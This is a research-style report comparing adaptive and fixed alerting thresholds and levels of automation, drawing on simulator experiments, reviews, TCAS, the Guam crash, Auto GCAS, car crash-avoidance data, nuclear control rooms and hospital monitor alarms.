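Even if an adaptive warning leads to some extra distraction, its earlier warnings may prevent more crashes than the distraction causes. Crash rates from the SAVE-IT simulator experiment can illustrate this. Distracted drivers crashed 75 per cent of the time without a warning and 18 per cent of the time with a flash and tone. Attentive drivers crashed about 15 per cent of the time, with or without a warning.

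The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose drivers are normally distracted in 20 per cent of emergencies, but in 30 per cent once they know an adaptive system is monitoring them. Suppose also that a distracted driver gets no useful warning if the camera fails to detect the distraction.

| System | Crashes per 100 emergencies |
|---|---|
| No warnings | 27 |
| Fixed warning, always on | 16 |
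| Fixed warning, switched off by a third of drivers | 19 |
| Adaptive warning that misses 1 distracted driver in 10 | 18 |
| Adaptive warning that misses 1 distracted driver in 3 | 22 |

Both adaptive systems are better than no warnings, even though drivers are distracted 50% more often with them. The adaptive warning is safer than a fixed warning that a third of drivers switch off, as long as the camera misses no more than about one in five distracted drivers. If all drivers kept the fixed warning on, the adaptive one would have no advantage, even with a perfect camera.

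The example leaves out one benefit of the adaptive warning, which is that it alerts distracted drivers earlier than a fixed one would. It also assumes that drivers do not become more distracted with a fixed warning, which they might. But it shows that the comparison depends heavily on whether drivers would switch off a fixed warning and keep an adaptive one on. The drives by Delphi employees lasted about four hours each, which was too short to find out.

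## Studies that test both approaches, and reviews that pool results

No known experiment has varied both the level of automation and the alerting threshold separately in the same task. Wickens and Colcombe, for example, varied the alerting threshold, but their pilots always dealt with the conflicting aircraft themselves. The Air Force drone experiments changed only the level of automation. Any comparison of the two approaches therefore relies on experiments with different tasks, participants and machines. Three studies come closer to testing both, but each leaves out part of the comparison.

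### False alarms and the level that pilots prefer

In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, US Air Force F-16 pilots flew simulated high-risk missions with a sensor that warned of missiles. The researchers tested three false-alarm rates. As false alarms became more common, the pilots trusted the sensor less, took longer to respond to its warnings, and preferred a lower level of automation. Pilots who had little trust in the sensor still preferred some automation to none, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty and danger of the task.

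Changing the threshold may therefore also change the level of automation people choose. However, the pilots' preferences don't show which level would have worked best at each false-alarm rate. A sensor that gives more false alarms without catching more missiles is also a worse sensor, so the result applies to thresholds only if people react the same way when extra false alarms come with fewer misses.

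### Alerts compared with automatic driving

Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, compared alerting the operator with having a machine take over a task. Sixty students each operated a simulated ground robot in four 24-minute missions. They steered it along a route with a joystick, looked for enemies in its video feed, and watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved.

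For 31 of the students, a beep could sound whenever the map changed, though they still had to work out what had changed and press the right button. For the other 29, the robot could drive itself. The help was on throughout two of the missions. In the other two it was adaptive, switching on when the map task became harder and off when it became easier. The map changed about four times a minute in easy periods and ten times in hard ones, when the changes were also harder to see.

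Taylor measured workload partly by heart rate variability, which tends to fall as mental workload rises. Higher variability in the table therefore means lower workload.

| Measure | Beeps, always on | Beeps, adaptive | Automatic driving, always on | Automatic driving, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 85.9% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| Map changes correctly identified | 59.7% | 50.3% | 43.3% | 40.8% |
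| Ability to tell enemies from others (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.929 | 0.943 | 0.915 | 0.933 |
| Heart rate variability, compared with rest | −2.1 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 11.2 |
| Workload as rated by students, out of 100 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 66.3 | 63.9 |

Adapting the beeps lowered workload on the heart measure (p = 0.019), while adapting the driving automation raised it (p = 0.028). Taylor concludes that help must match the kind of demand a task makes. The map and the video made heavy visual demands on the students, which a beep could relieve. Driving was easy, with eight turns in 24 minutes, so automating it relieved very little.

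The heart measurements only weakly support this conclusion. Both differences were only about a quarter of a standard deviation, the students' own ratings of their workload hardly changed, and a measure of engagement based on brain activity showed no significant differences. A simpler explanation is that students whose robot drove itself for only half of the mission had to do more driving, while students who heard beeps for only half of the mission noticed fewer map changes and so had fewer to respond to.

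The adaptive help also came at poor times. Taylor made the system switch three minutes late, to imitate the time a real system would need to detect a change in workload. But each hard or easy period lasted at most six minutes, so the help was on for exactly half of the hard time and half of the easy time. The experiment compares constant help with half as much help, and cannot show what well-timed help would do.

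When students had the beeps for half as long, the share of map changes they noticed fell by 16 percentage points. Both groups were slightly better at spotting enemies when the help was adaptive. Students thought they had performed better in the adaptive missions, although those with beeps had missed far more map changes.

Taylor's experiment provides little evidence about thresholds because the beeps were never wrong, so there was no trade-off between misses and false alarms. Switching the beeps off is an extreme change of threshold. A real alerting system would more often become somewhat more selective, which the students never experienced. The two kinds of help also served different tasks, one hard and one easy. To test the level of automation in the same task, the software would have had to identify the map changes as well as announce them.

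### A car that adapts its warning and its braking

An emergency system in a car warns the driver and brakes, so it can adapt both the warnings and the braking to the driver's attention. Weber, Dangelmaier and colleagues (2020), in *User rating and acceptance of attention-adaptive driver safety systems*, tested such a system with 72 drivers in a simulator. Porsche supported the work, which was part of developing safety functions for sports cars. Weber and colleagues explain that sports car drivers often find needless warnings annoying and may switch the system off.

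| System and driver | Warning | Short brake pulse | Partial braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed system, any driver | Symbol and tone at a set time | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive system, distracted driver | Visual warning and tone earlier, 4 seconds before impact | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive system, attentive driver | Visual warning only, 1.6 seconds before impact | No | Yes, together with the warning |

Each step followed only if the driver had not yet braked. In the paper's timelines, partial braking began at the same point in all three cases. The adaptation therefore moved the warning threshold and removed one of the car's actions, the brake pulse, when the driver was attentive. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

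One adaptive version displayed the same warning symbol as the fixed system, and the other used a bar in a head-up display. In the first drive, a tractor suddenly pulled out in front of the car while half of the drivers were busy with a counting task. The attentive drivers all braked before any of the systems gave a warning, so their drives did not really test the systems. Weber and colleagues nevertheless treat this result as confirmation that the adaptive systems are at least as safe for attentive drivers.

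Among the distracted drivers, each adaptive version gave about four times as many warnings as the fixed system, and every driver they warned then braked without further prompting. The fixed system used the brake pulse twice and partial braking once. This suggests one way the two approaches affect each other, since a lower warning threshold could reduce the car's need to take over. The evidence is slight, though, because only about 12 distracted drivers had each system if the drivers were spread evenly.

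In the second part, each person was given a detailed explanation of how two of the systems differed, then compared them while the car drove itself. About 49 per cent preferred the adaptive version with the head-up display, 31 per cent the fixed system and 20 per cent the adaptive version with the ordinary symbol. The differences were not significant, but they don't suggest that people valued the adaptation itself, since people chose the fixed system more often than the adaptive one that looked the same.

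Opinions about timing also depended on the display. When people were distracted, almost 65 per cent thought the version with the head-up display warned at the right time, compared with about 45 per cent for the other adaptive version, which warned at the same moment. When they were attentive, nearly 60 per cent thought the fixed system's timing was right, while 40 per cent found the adaptive systems a little late. By contrast, most of the Delphi employees who tested SAVE-IT liked fewer alerts, possibly because they were driving and could brake early themselves, whereas the people in this comparison had to wait for the car to act.

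### What the reviews counted

Three recent reviews all define adaptive automation as a change in the division of work between person and machine. That definition leaves out changes to the alerting threshold, so the reviews do not make up for the lack of a direct comparison, though pooling many studies could in principle.

Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, found 14,001 records in five databases, or 7,591 after removing duplicates. Of these, 44 used the term "adaptive automation", and they kept the 14 that reported empirical findings, including six on cars and five on aerospace. They would have excluded an experiment on adjustable alerts that didn't use that term, and they acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work.

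Saghafian and colleagues sorted the findings into themes and did not calculate effect sizes. They conclude that adaptive automation can improve performance more than other arrangements, with drawbacks that depend on the setting. Situation awareness and trust tended to be higher when people controlled the automation themselves. Some of these general statements rest on one or two experiments. For instance, they cite one experiment in which adaptive automation led to better performance than adaptable automation, and a paper by Calhoun that reports the opposite across direct comparisons. A thematic review cannot weigh such results against each other. Saghafian and colleagues point out that most of the research covers normal operation, so it cannot show what happens when the automation breaks down.

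Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, calculated average effects from 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. Each study compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. The measure, Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average improvement (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others, figures not given |
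| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

If these figures are right, the average person with adaptive automation had a lower workload than about 69 per cent of people without it, and performed better than about 64 per cent. The safety result matters most to the case for adaptive automation, because Onnasch and colleagues found that people cope worse with failures at high fixed levels of automation. But Johnson's safety category combines responses to failures with scores for situation awareness, which can improve even if people handle failures no better.

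The choice of comparison is a larger problem. Almost any automation reduces workload compared with doing everything by hand, so an average that mixes comparisons against manual work with comparisons against fixed automation can't show how much adapting the level contributed. Johnson also pooled adaptive systems, which change the level themselves, with adaptable systems, which let the user change it, so the average can't help a designer choose between them.

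Readers can't check the calculation either. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, and the reference list has only 22 entries, several of them works of theory. Johnson says in the method section that the paper will report statistics on how much the results varied between studies, but it gives none. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be a strange coincidence for outcomes that different sets of studies measured in different ways. Two of the references have links with tags from ChatGPT, which is another reason to want the data behind the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

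Johnson reports, without giving figures, that triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest improvements and triggers based on performance the smallest. This fits the process-control experiment in which a performance trigger made people more tired and anxious. Only two of the reviewed studies tested whether people kept their manual skills, and the results were mixed. The review excluded papers that used "adaptive automation" to mean anything other than reallocating work, so it does not cover changes to alerting thresholds.

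The US Army's review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), covers aviation only. The team found 2,555 records and narrowed them to 133 articles. Most of these were literature reviews or design proposals that demonstrated no working system. Removing them left 13 studies, from which the team drew 40 recommendations, then condensed them into ten using their own judgement. The ten include adjusting tasks to the pilot's mental state, keeping manual control available and explaining the system's decisions.

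Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues give no effect sizes, and several of the 13 studies did not test adaptive automation. One evaluated checklists in an augmented-reality headset, and another compared fixed levels of automation in a simulated lunar landing. The ten recommendations are therefore reasonable advice rather than pooled evidence.

One study in the Army review does concern adapting alerts. Dehais and colleagues used brain signals to predict when a pilot was about to miss an alarm from mental overload. The resulting recommendation is to change the alarm's form at such moments, for example from a sound to something the pilot can see or feel. The evidence needed to trigger the alarm would stay the same.

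### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would need a task in which a machine can either alert people or act for them. Simulated air traffic control would work, with software that gives each pair of aircraft a danger score. At the lower level of automation, the software would highlight a dangerous pair and leave the decision to the controller. At the higher level, it would redirect one aircraft unless the controller vetoed the change. Both levels must use the same scores, or the benefit of more accurate scores could be mistaken for a benefit of the automation level.

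The experimenters would first test each level of automation at several fixed alerting thresholds. Suppose the detector has a d-prime of 2 and a session contains 20 real conflicts and 200 harmless pairs.

| Threshold | Conflicts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below halfway | 20 | 100 |
| Halfway | 17 | 32 |
| One standard deviation above halfway | 10 | 5 |

With the lowest threshold, a controller would receive 100 needless alerts at the lower level of automation, while at the higher level the software would try to redirect 100 aircraft needlessly. Some controllers might tolerate the alerts but not the manoeuvres. An experiment that used a single threshold for both levels could therefore favour whichever level that threshold suited.

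The best fixed combination would then be the standard for judging three adaptive systems: one that changes only the threshold, one that changes only the level, and one that changes both. All three would respond to the same trigger, such as the controller's gaze or a workload index. Performance would be a poor trigger because, at the higher level, it partly measures the software. Each adaptive group would also need a yoked group. Without one, as with Taylor's half-time beeps, nobody could tell whether a result came from the timing of the help or the amount.

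In routine work, the experimenters would count unresolved conflicts and needless manoeuvres, measure workload, and score performance on a second task that competes for attention. They would set the penalty for each kind of mistake in advance, since the best threshold depends on those penalties. Participants would need several sessions for any tendency to rely on the system to develop.

The experiment should then include two kinds of failure. In one, the detector misses a conflict, which tests whether people still check for themselves when the system gives no alert. In the other, the software stops working and the controller must manage without it. Both must be rare and unannounced. In the lunar landing study that Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues describe, people detected failures more accurately when failures were frequent, whatever the level of automation. An experiment with frequent failures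 would therefore make people look more watchful than they are at work.

Studies of rare failures need many participants, because each person provides only one or two useful results. If 80 per cent of people coped with a failure under one system and 60 per cent under another, an experiment would need about 82 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the fixed system with the three adaptive ones would take about 330 people, before adding any yoked groups. Taylor's study had 60 participants, and the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues had 204.

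## Records from aircraft, cars and nuclear plants

Pilots, controllers and drivers at work face real consequences that simulators can't impose, and over millions of hours they meet emergencies too rare to study in experiments. Records of that work can show whether a design keeps working in daily use and what happens when it fails. They are much weaker evidence of causes, because nobody randomly assigns aircraft or cars to different alerting thresholds, and a new system usually arrives along with new training, better sensors and newer vehicles. The records also overrepresent failures, since investigators document crashes in detail but nobody records when a driver brakes in time.

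### A threshold that changes with altitude

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System used on airliners, automatically changes its alerting threshold. It entered regular service in the United States in 1990. According to a booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), TCAS repeatedly divides the distance to each nearby aircraft by the speed at which the two are closing, which gives the time left until they are closest. It makes a similar calculation for the difference in altitude. If both times fall below a limit, it alerts the pilots. A *traffic advisory* tells them to look for the other aircraft, and a *resolution advisory* tells them how to avoid it by climbing, descending or levelling off. Two aircraft that approach each other slowly could get very close before either time fell below its limit, so TCAS also uses fixed minimum distances.

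The time limits depend on the aircraft's own altitude.

| Altitude | Limit for a traffic advisory | Limit for a resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above the ground | 20 seconds | None given |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above the ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
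| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

A longer limit has the same effect as a lower alerting threshold. If two aircraft are closing at 600 knots, a limit of 35 seconds produces an alert when they are 5.8 nautical miles apart, and a limit of 15 seconds produces one at 2.5 nautical miles. The FAA describes the choice as a trade-off between necessary protection and unnecessary advisories. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, manufacturers built collision-avoidance systems that worked in staged encounters. But the FAA and the airlines concluded that these systems would give too many needless alarms in the crowded air around airports, and that crews would stop believing the alarms.

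Altitude is a crude trigger because it doesn't depend on whether the pilots have already seen the other aircraft or are too busy to look. But it needs no sensor on the pilot, and a crew can learn exactly when it will change the threshold. Pilots can also switch off resolution advisories or put the whole system on standby. The design allows controllers on the ground to lower the system's sensitivity by radio, but pilots, controllers and the FAA have not agreed on using this, and nobody uses it in US airspace. Since version 7.0, the sensitivity cannot drop while two aircraft are coordinating their manoeuvres, which prevents one kind of rapid switching.

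The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would leave fewer than a tenth of the near mid-air collisions that would happen without it, even counting some that it would cause. The studies evaluated the whole system and did not compare it with a version that has the same limits at every altitude. The long service of TCAS shows that an adaptive threshold is workable, but without that comparison it does not show whether an adaptive threshold is better than a fixed one.

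In service, pilots also did not follow most initial advisories to reverse direction, such as an order to climb while they were descending. Version 7.0 of TCAS dealt with some of these cases by first advising pilots to limit their climb or descent. According to FAA slides from 2024, the time limits still rise with altitude.

### The warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into high ground while approaching the airport on Guam at night. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a ground-based system called minimum safe altitude warning could have detected that the aircraft was too low. The system uses radar data to alert controllers, who then warn the crew.

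Staff at Guam had almost entirely disabled the minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) records that settings they prepared in March 1993 confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. This ring makes up less than 4 per cent of the area inside its outer edge, and none of it is near the runway. Silencing the fire bell in an airliner is a similarly extreme change to the threshold, but it lasts for less than half a minute, while the change at Guam lasted for more than four years.

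When the FAA simulated the flight without the restriction, the system gave an alert about 64 seconds before the crash. The alert could have prevented the crash only if the radar controller had alerted the tower, the tower had called the crew, and the crew had acted. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's poor execution of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to check it. It listed the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and the FAA's inhibition and poor management of the warning as contributing factors.

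Guam's staff had a real problem with nuisance alerts, but they addressed it only by changing the alerting threshold. A better detector might have removed some false alerts without silencing the true ones. By 1997 manufacturers had developed a cockpit system that used digital maps to warn of terrain ahead. In a second simulation, this system would have given the crew a caution about 60 seconds before impact and a warning to pull up at about 45 seconds, without needing a controller to relay them. The system was not yet certified for that model of aircraft.

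The NTSB report describes similar trouble elsewhere:

- **Kansas City, 1989.** An airliner struck transmission cables on its approach. The warning did not sound because the aircraft was inside an area that designers had excluded to reduce false alerts.
- **Near Washington, 1996.** A light aircraft crashed after setting off four low-altitude alerts. The controllers did not remember seeing or hearing any. An investigator found heavy paper taped over the only loudspeaker for these alerts in the radar room.
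- **Houston, 1998.** A business jet crashed on approach to a runway where the warning altitude was 100 feet. Under the FAA's own procedures it should have been 402 feet.
- **Aspen.** The FAA had taken the system out of service because of false alerts in the mountains, and had told pilots so.

After Kansas City, the NTSB asked the FAA to keep excluded areas as small as possible. The FAA issued guidance on doing so in 1993 and reviewed the settings at 190 facilities in 1995. According to its records, it inspected Guam in July 1995, yet the ring was still there two years later. When the FAA surveyed air traffic staff after the crash, the staff disagreed about who had the authority to adjust the settings. An adjustable threshold is risky in such conditions because people are annoyed by nuisance alerts every day but don't notice that alerts are missing until an aircraft needs one.

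### Whether controllers ignored true alerts

In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the United States centres that handle cruising aircraft. They based the estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored might count as a nuisance.

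Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close together. Of these alerts, 45 per cent were false, with the share ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded later. Many controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

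A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five facilities and a nearly identical set of 497 alerts. It also reports that a higher rate of false alerts was not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close.

Controllers could do this because, unlike a driver looking at a phone, they had independent evidence. They were watching the same traffic on radar, and alerts often concerned a problem they were already solving. Wickens and colleagues also found that when a conflict was hard to picture, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received, even though these are the conflicts for which they most need help. The researchers saw no need for a substantial change to the alerting software, but suggested that designers might improve it for such conflicts.

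The result is reassuring about one kind of alert at one range of false-alarm rates. It comes from only five facilities, which may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alarms. Even at the highest false-alarm rate, 42 per cent of conflict alerts were true, whereas Friedman-Berg and colleagues estimated that only about 9 per cent of low-altitude warnings were useful. A controller might sensibly check every conflict alert and start to neglect low-altitude warnings.

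*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that during 11 months, 313 of 315 conflict alerts in an area of West African upper airspace were false. One cause was that the system combined position data from different sensors incorrectly, which raising the alerting threshold would not fix.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) write in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that fighter pilots also quickly learned to tune out ground-collision warnings. They call excessive nuisance warnings the main limitation of the technology of the time. Flying into the ground remained the leading cause of aircraft losses in the US Air Force, which then developed a system that takes control of the aircraft.

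The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 G. The system then returns control to the pilot.

The designers of Auto GCAS worried as much about needless takeovers as about crashes. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a contractor's report for the FAA, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) give three principles: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) explicitly rank preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. LeClair and colleagues point out that operators often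 ignore or disable systems that give many nuisance alerts. Fighter pilots also have good reasons to fly low and dive steeply, so a system that took over early would interfere constantly.

The system must wait as long as it can to avoid interfering with the pilot, and a harder pull lets it wait longer. A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 210 metres of height in a 5-G recovery and about 800 metres in a 2-G recovery, not counting the height lost while it rolls upright and builds up the pull. The gentler recovery has to begin nearly five seconds sooner, when the pilot may well be about to pull out anyway. A warning would have to come earlier still, because the aircraft would lose another 250 metres if the pilot took two seconds to respond.

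A takeover can therefore have a stricter threshold than a warning that protects against the same danger. Raising the level of automation allowed the Air Force to cut the nuisance alerts that had made the warnings ineffective. The Air Force changed the level of automation and the threshold together, and much of the benefit probably depended on the combination.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* (2021) credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots since it entered service on the F-16 in 2014. The laboratory's later count, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to such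 accidents.

Counting an incident as a save means judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with the F-22, which has its own version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the software, counts only one as definite. Some cases leave little doubt. In one that Air Force Reserve Command describes, the system recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had lost consciousness and so could not have responded to a warning at any threshold.

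The counts leave out needless takeovers and hours flown, so they cannot give the rate of either benefit or harm. Air forces evidently find the evidence good enough to adopt the system. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Some versions combine a warning with a takeover. On the F-35A, the system first prompts the pilot and takes control only if the pilot does not respond, as Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. LeClair and colleagues propose a similar sequence for small civilian aircraft and would let the pilot disconnect the system at any time. Civilian autopilots generally pull less than 2 G, so they would have to act earlier. The team's 53 test flights, totaling 61 hours, still produced few nuisances. LeClair and colleagues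 think that giving the system several escape routes, instead of only a straight pull-up, reduces the force it needs. Low flight in mountains remains especially difficult.

### Warning and braking in cars

The records from cars are far larger. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems in 22 US states. In 2022, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and the US government pool their data, published a larger analysis of about 47 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2020.

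| Reduction in crashes where the car hit the vehicle ahead | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, all crashes | 27% | 50% |
| Cicchino, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| Partnership, all crashes | 16% | 49% |
| Partnership, crashes with injuries | 19% | 53% |

If the cars and drivers were otherwise alike, adding automatic braking to a warning would prevent about a third of the remaining crashes by Cicchino's figures, and about 39 per cent by the partnership's. This agrees with the probability argument for letting a machine act when a driver may not respond. In 2025 the partnership reported that automatic braking reduced crashes by 52 per cent for model years 2021 to 2023, up from 46 per cent for 2015 to 2017.

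The cars and drivers also differed in other ways, though. Buyers who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully. Cars that only warn tend to be different models from those that also brake, and they often have older sensors, so better detection may explain part of the gap. Adjusting statistically for the driver's age or the type of car removes only some of these differences. Neither analysis varied the alerting threshold, and a car that brakes may also warn at a different moment from one that only warns.

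Cicchino also found that cars with both warning and automatic braking were 20 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, while those with a warning alone were 13 per cent less likely. Sudden braking, whether needed or not, gives the driver behind less time to react. The increase is a reason to keep the threshold for automatic braking strict, although crash reports cannot show how many of these cars had braked needlessly.

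### Which warnings drivers switch off

Many cars let the driver choose an early, medium or late collision warning, or turn the warning off. Off is the most extreme setting and the easiest for researchers to observe. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, checked nearly a thousand cars that owners had brought to dealers for service. Front crash prevention systems were on in 93 per cent of the cars that had them, but systems for keeping the car in its lane were on in only 51 per cent.

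Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016) found much the same in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, which followed nearly 2,000 General Motors cars for a year. Drivers had the lane warning off about half of the time. It was off 71 per cent of the time in cars that beeped and 38 per cent of the time in cars that vibrated the seat. The owners of the two kinds of car may also have differed. Still, the gap suggests that designers may be able to keep drivers using a warning by changing its form, without changing its threshold.

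These figures weaken the case for adaptive collision warnings. In the earlier invented example, the adaptive warning led to slightly fewer crashes only because a third of drivers switched the fixed one off. If only 7 per cent switch it off, about 16 of every 100 emergencies end in a crash with the fixed warning, compared with 18 with an adaptive warning that misses one distracted driver in ten. Adaptation could help more with lane warnings, because so many drivers reject the fixed version.

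### Nuclear plants

In *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found few examples of adaptive automation in nuclear plants. They described all of them as "operator commanded", which this report calls adaptable. They did not expect plants to use other triggers, such as the operator's workload, in the near future.

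General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a Power Generation Control System with three levels, which the operators select. In manual operation, they get no help. In semi-automated operation, the system monitors the plant and gives guidance, and in automatic operation it carries out the control actions. It may never change a safety system and must prompt the operator to make the change. The French utility EdF built a prototype called FITNESS that let operators choose how many steps of a procedure to automate, but nobody published a test of how well people worked with it.

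NuScale, which designs small reactors, planned to run up to 12 of them from one control room with at least six operators. When O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016, the unfinished design relied on what the review calls "operation by consent". For example, if the boron concentration in a reactor's coolant needs to change, the automation recommends an action, and the operator accepts, modifies or rejects it. During startup, the automation pauses after each sequence until an operator has checked the result. NuScale also planned to have operators occasionally do some automated tasks by hand to keep up their skills.

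However, General Electric's system returns to manual operation without a command after a major disturbance, such as an emergency reactor shutdown. This is the opposite of Rouse's idea that help should increase with demand, and it resembles the car that handed the steering back to distracted drivers. The designers may have had a good reason, since automation for normal operation could do the wrong thing in an abnormal plant, and separate safety systems still act. But the switch gives operators extra work just when they have to deal with the disturbance.

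When a reactor in NuScale's design shuts down, that reactor's alarm system enters a "transient alarm response" mode, which silences alarms automatically so that operators can concentrate on the important ones. The large overview display also rearranges itself to suit the event. The alarm mode is closer to an adaptive threshold than to a change in who does the work, although O'Hara and Higgins class it as adaptive automation. Like the settings at Guam, it could hide an alarm that matters, but it lasts only for a particular event and applies under conditions the designers chose in advance.

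The main risk identified in the review is that operators will lose track of a system whose role keeps changing. They have to know which tasks are currently theirs and when that has changed, and they may be slower to notice that the automation is failing. A system that changes roles must also communicate more, which can interrupt people at work. Controlling the automation takes effort, and if the controls are cumbersome, operators may avoid using them. With six people for 12 reactors, the operators could not simply go back to doing everything by hand.

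O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improved performance in the studies they reviewed, but most of those studies come from outside the nuclear industry. They count the 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues as support, although its adaptive and static conditions gave people nearly the same help. They are more critical of an experiment by Shaw and colleagues, in which students controlled three drones. The students did best when they could choose among three levels of automation, but the comparison was with manual control, so the benefit may have come from having automation at all. When something unexpected happened, having more levels made no significant difference.

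## Records from hospitals and breast screening

In hospitals, the people who hear the alarms can often change the thresholds. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a vital sign crosses an upper or lower limit, and a nurse can usually change both limits. The records from breast screening include a large randomised trial of a system in daily use, which those from aircraft and cars do not. In that trial, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score helped determine how many radiologists read the scan.

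### Why bedside monitors alarm so often

*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* lists the standard alarm limits in one intensive care unit. An alarm sounds if the heart rate falls below 50 or rises above 120 beats a minute, if the patient takes fewer than 8 or more than 30 breaths a minute, or if blood oxygen saturation falls below 88 per cent. Blood pressure has six more limits. Each limit is a separate alerting threshold, so a patient with several sensors can set off an alarm in many ways.

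On children's wards, monitors give an average of 42 to 155 alarms per patient per day, and at most about 1 per cent of them need a response. Crying, drinking or coughing can push a child's readings past the alarm limits, and a badly attached electrode can produce a signal that resembles a disturbed heart rhythm. By the rule for acting on an alert, going to the bedside every time is worthwhile only if missing a real emergency is at least 99 times as bad as a wasted trip. In a hospital, missing one may well be that bad, so nurses can't sensibly ignore the alarms.

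The alarms are also concentrated in a few patients. Lehet, Lopez and colleagues describe a unit where two patients caused 54 per cent of all alarms in 24 hours. Standard limits suit a typical patient, so a patient whose normal heart rate lies near a limit will set off alarms repeatedly.

Staff can change the default limits for a whole unit, adjust them for one patient, or replace a sound with a visual signal. They can also add a delay, so that a vital sign must stay beyond its limit for some seconds before the alarm sounds. The intensive care unit above lowered its oxygen limit from 90 to 88 per cent in 2016 and lengthened the delay from 10 to 15 seconds. A dip to 85 per cent that lasts 12 seconds would have set off the alarm before the change but not after it. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that combining new defaults with delays reduces alarms the most,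 but that most hospitals accept the manufacturer's settings.

### Changing the limits for a whole ward

Boston Medical Center made the best-known change of defaults, on a unit where heart patients wear portable monitors. Many of the alarms were low-priority warnings that stopped by themselves when the heart rate returned to normal. The hospital cut back these warnings and turned the important ones into crisis alarms, which a nurse has to deal with. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the hospital reported no harm from missed alarms. After the six-week pilot, it extended the approach to all its medical and surgical wards, according to Medical Xpress' *Boston Medical Center alleviates alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* (2014).

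The pilot compared one unit before and after the change, with no control group. A few patients cause most of the alarms, so the total can fall when those patients leave. If the two patients in Lehet and colleagues' example had gone home, alarms in their unit would have fallen by more than half with no change to any setting. Patient turnover probably doesn't explain a fall of 89 per cent, but it may explain smaller falls in similar studies.

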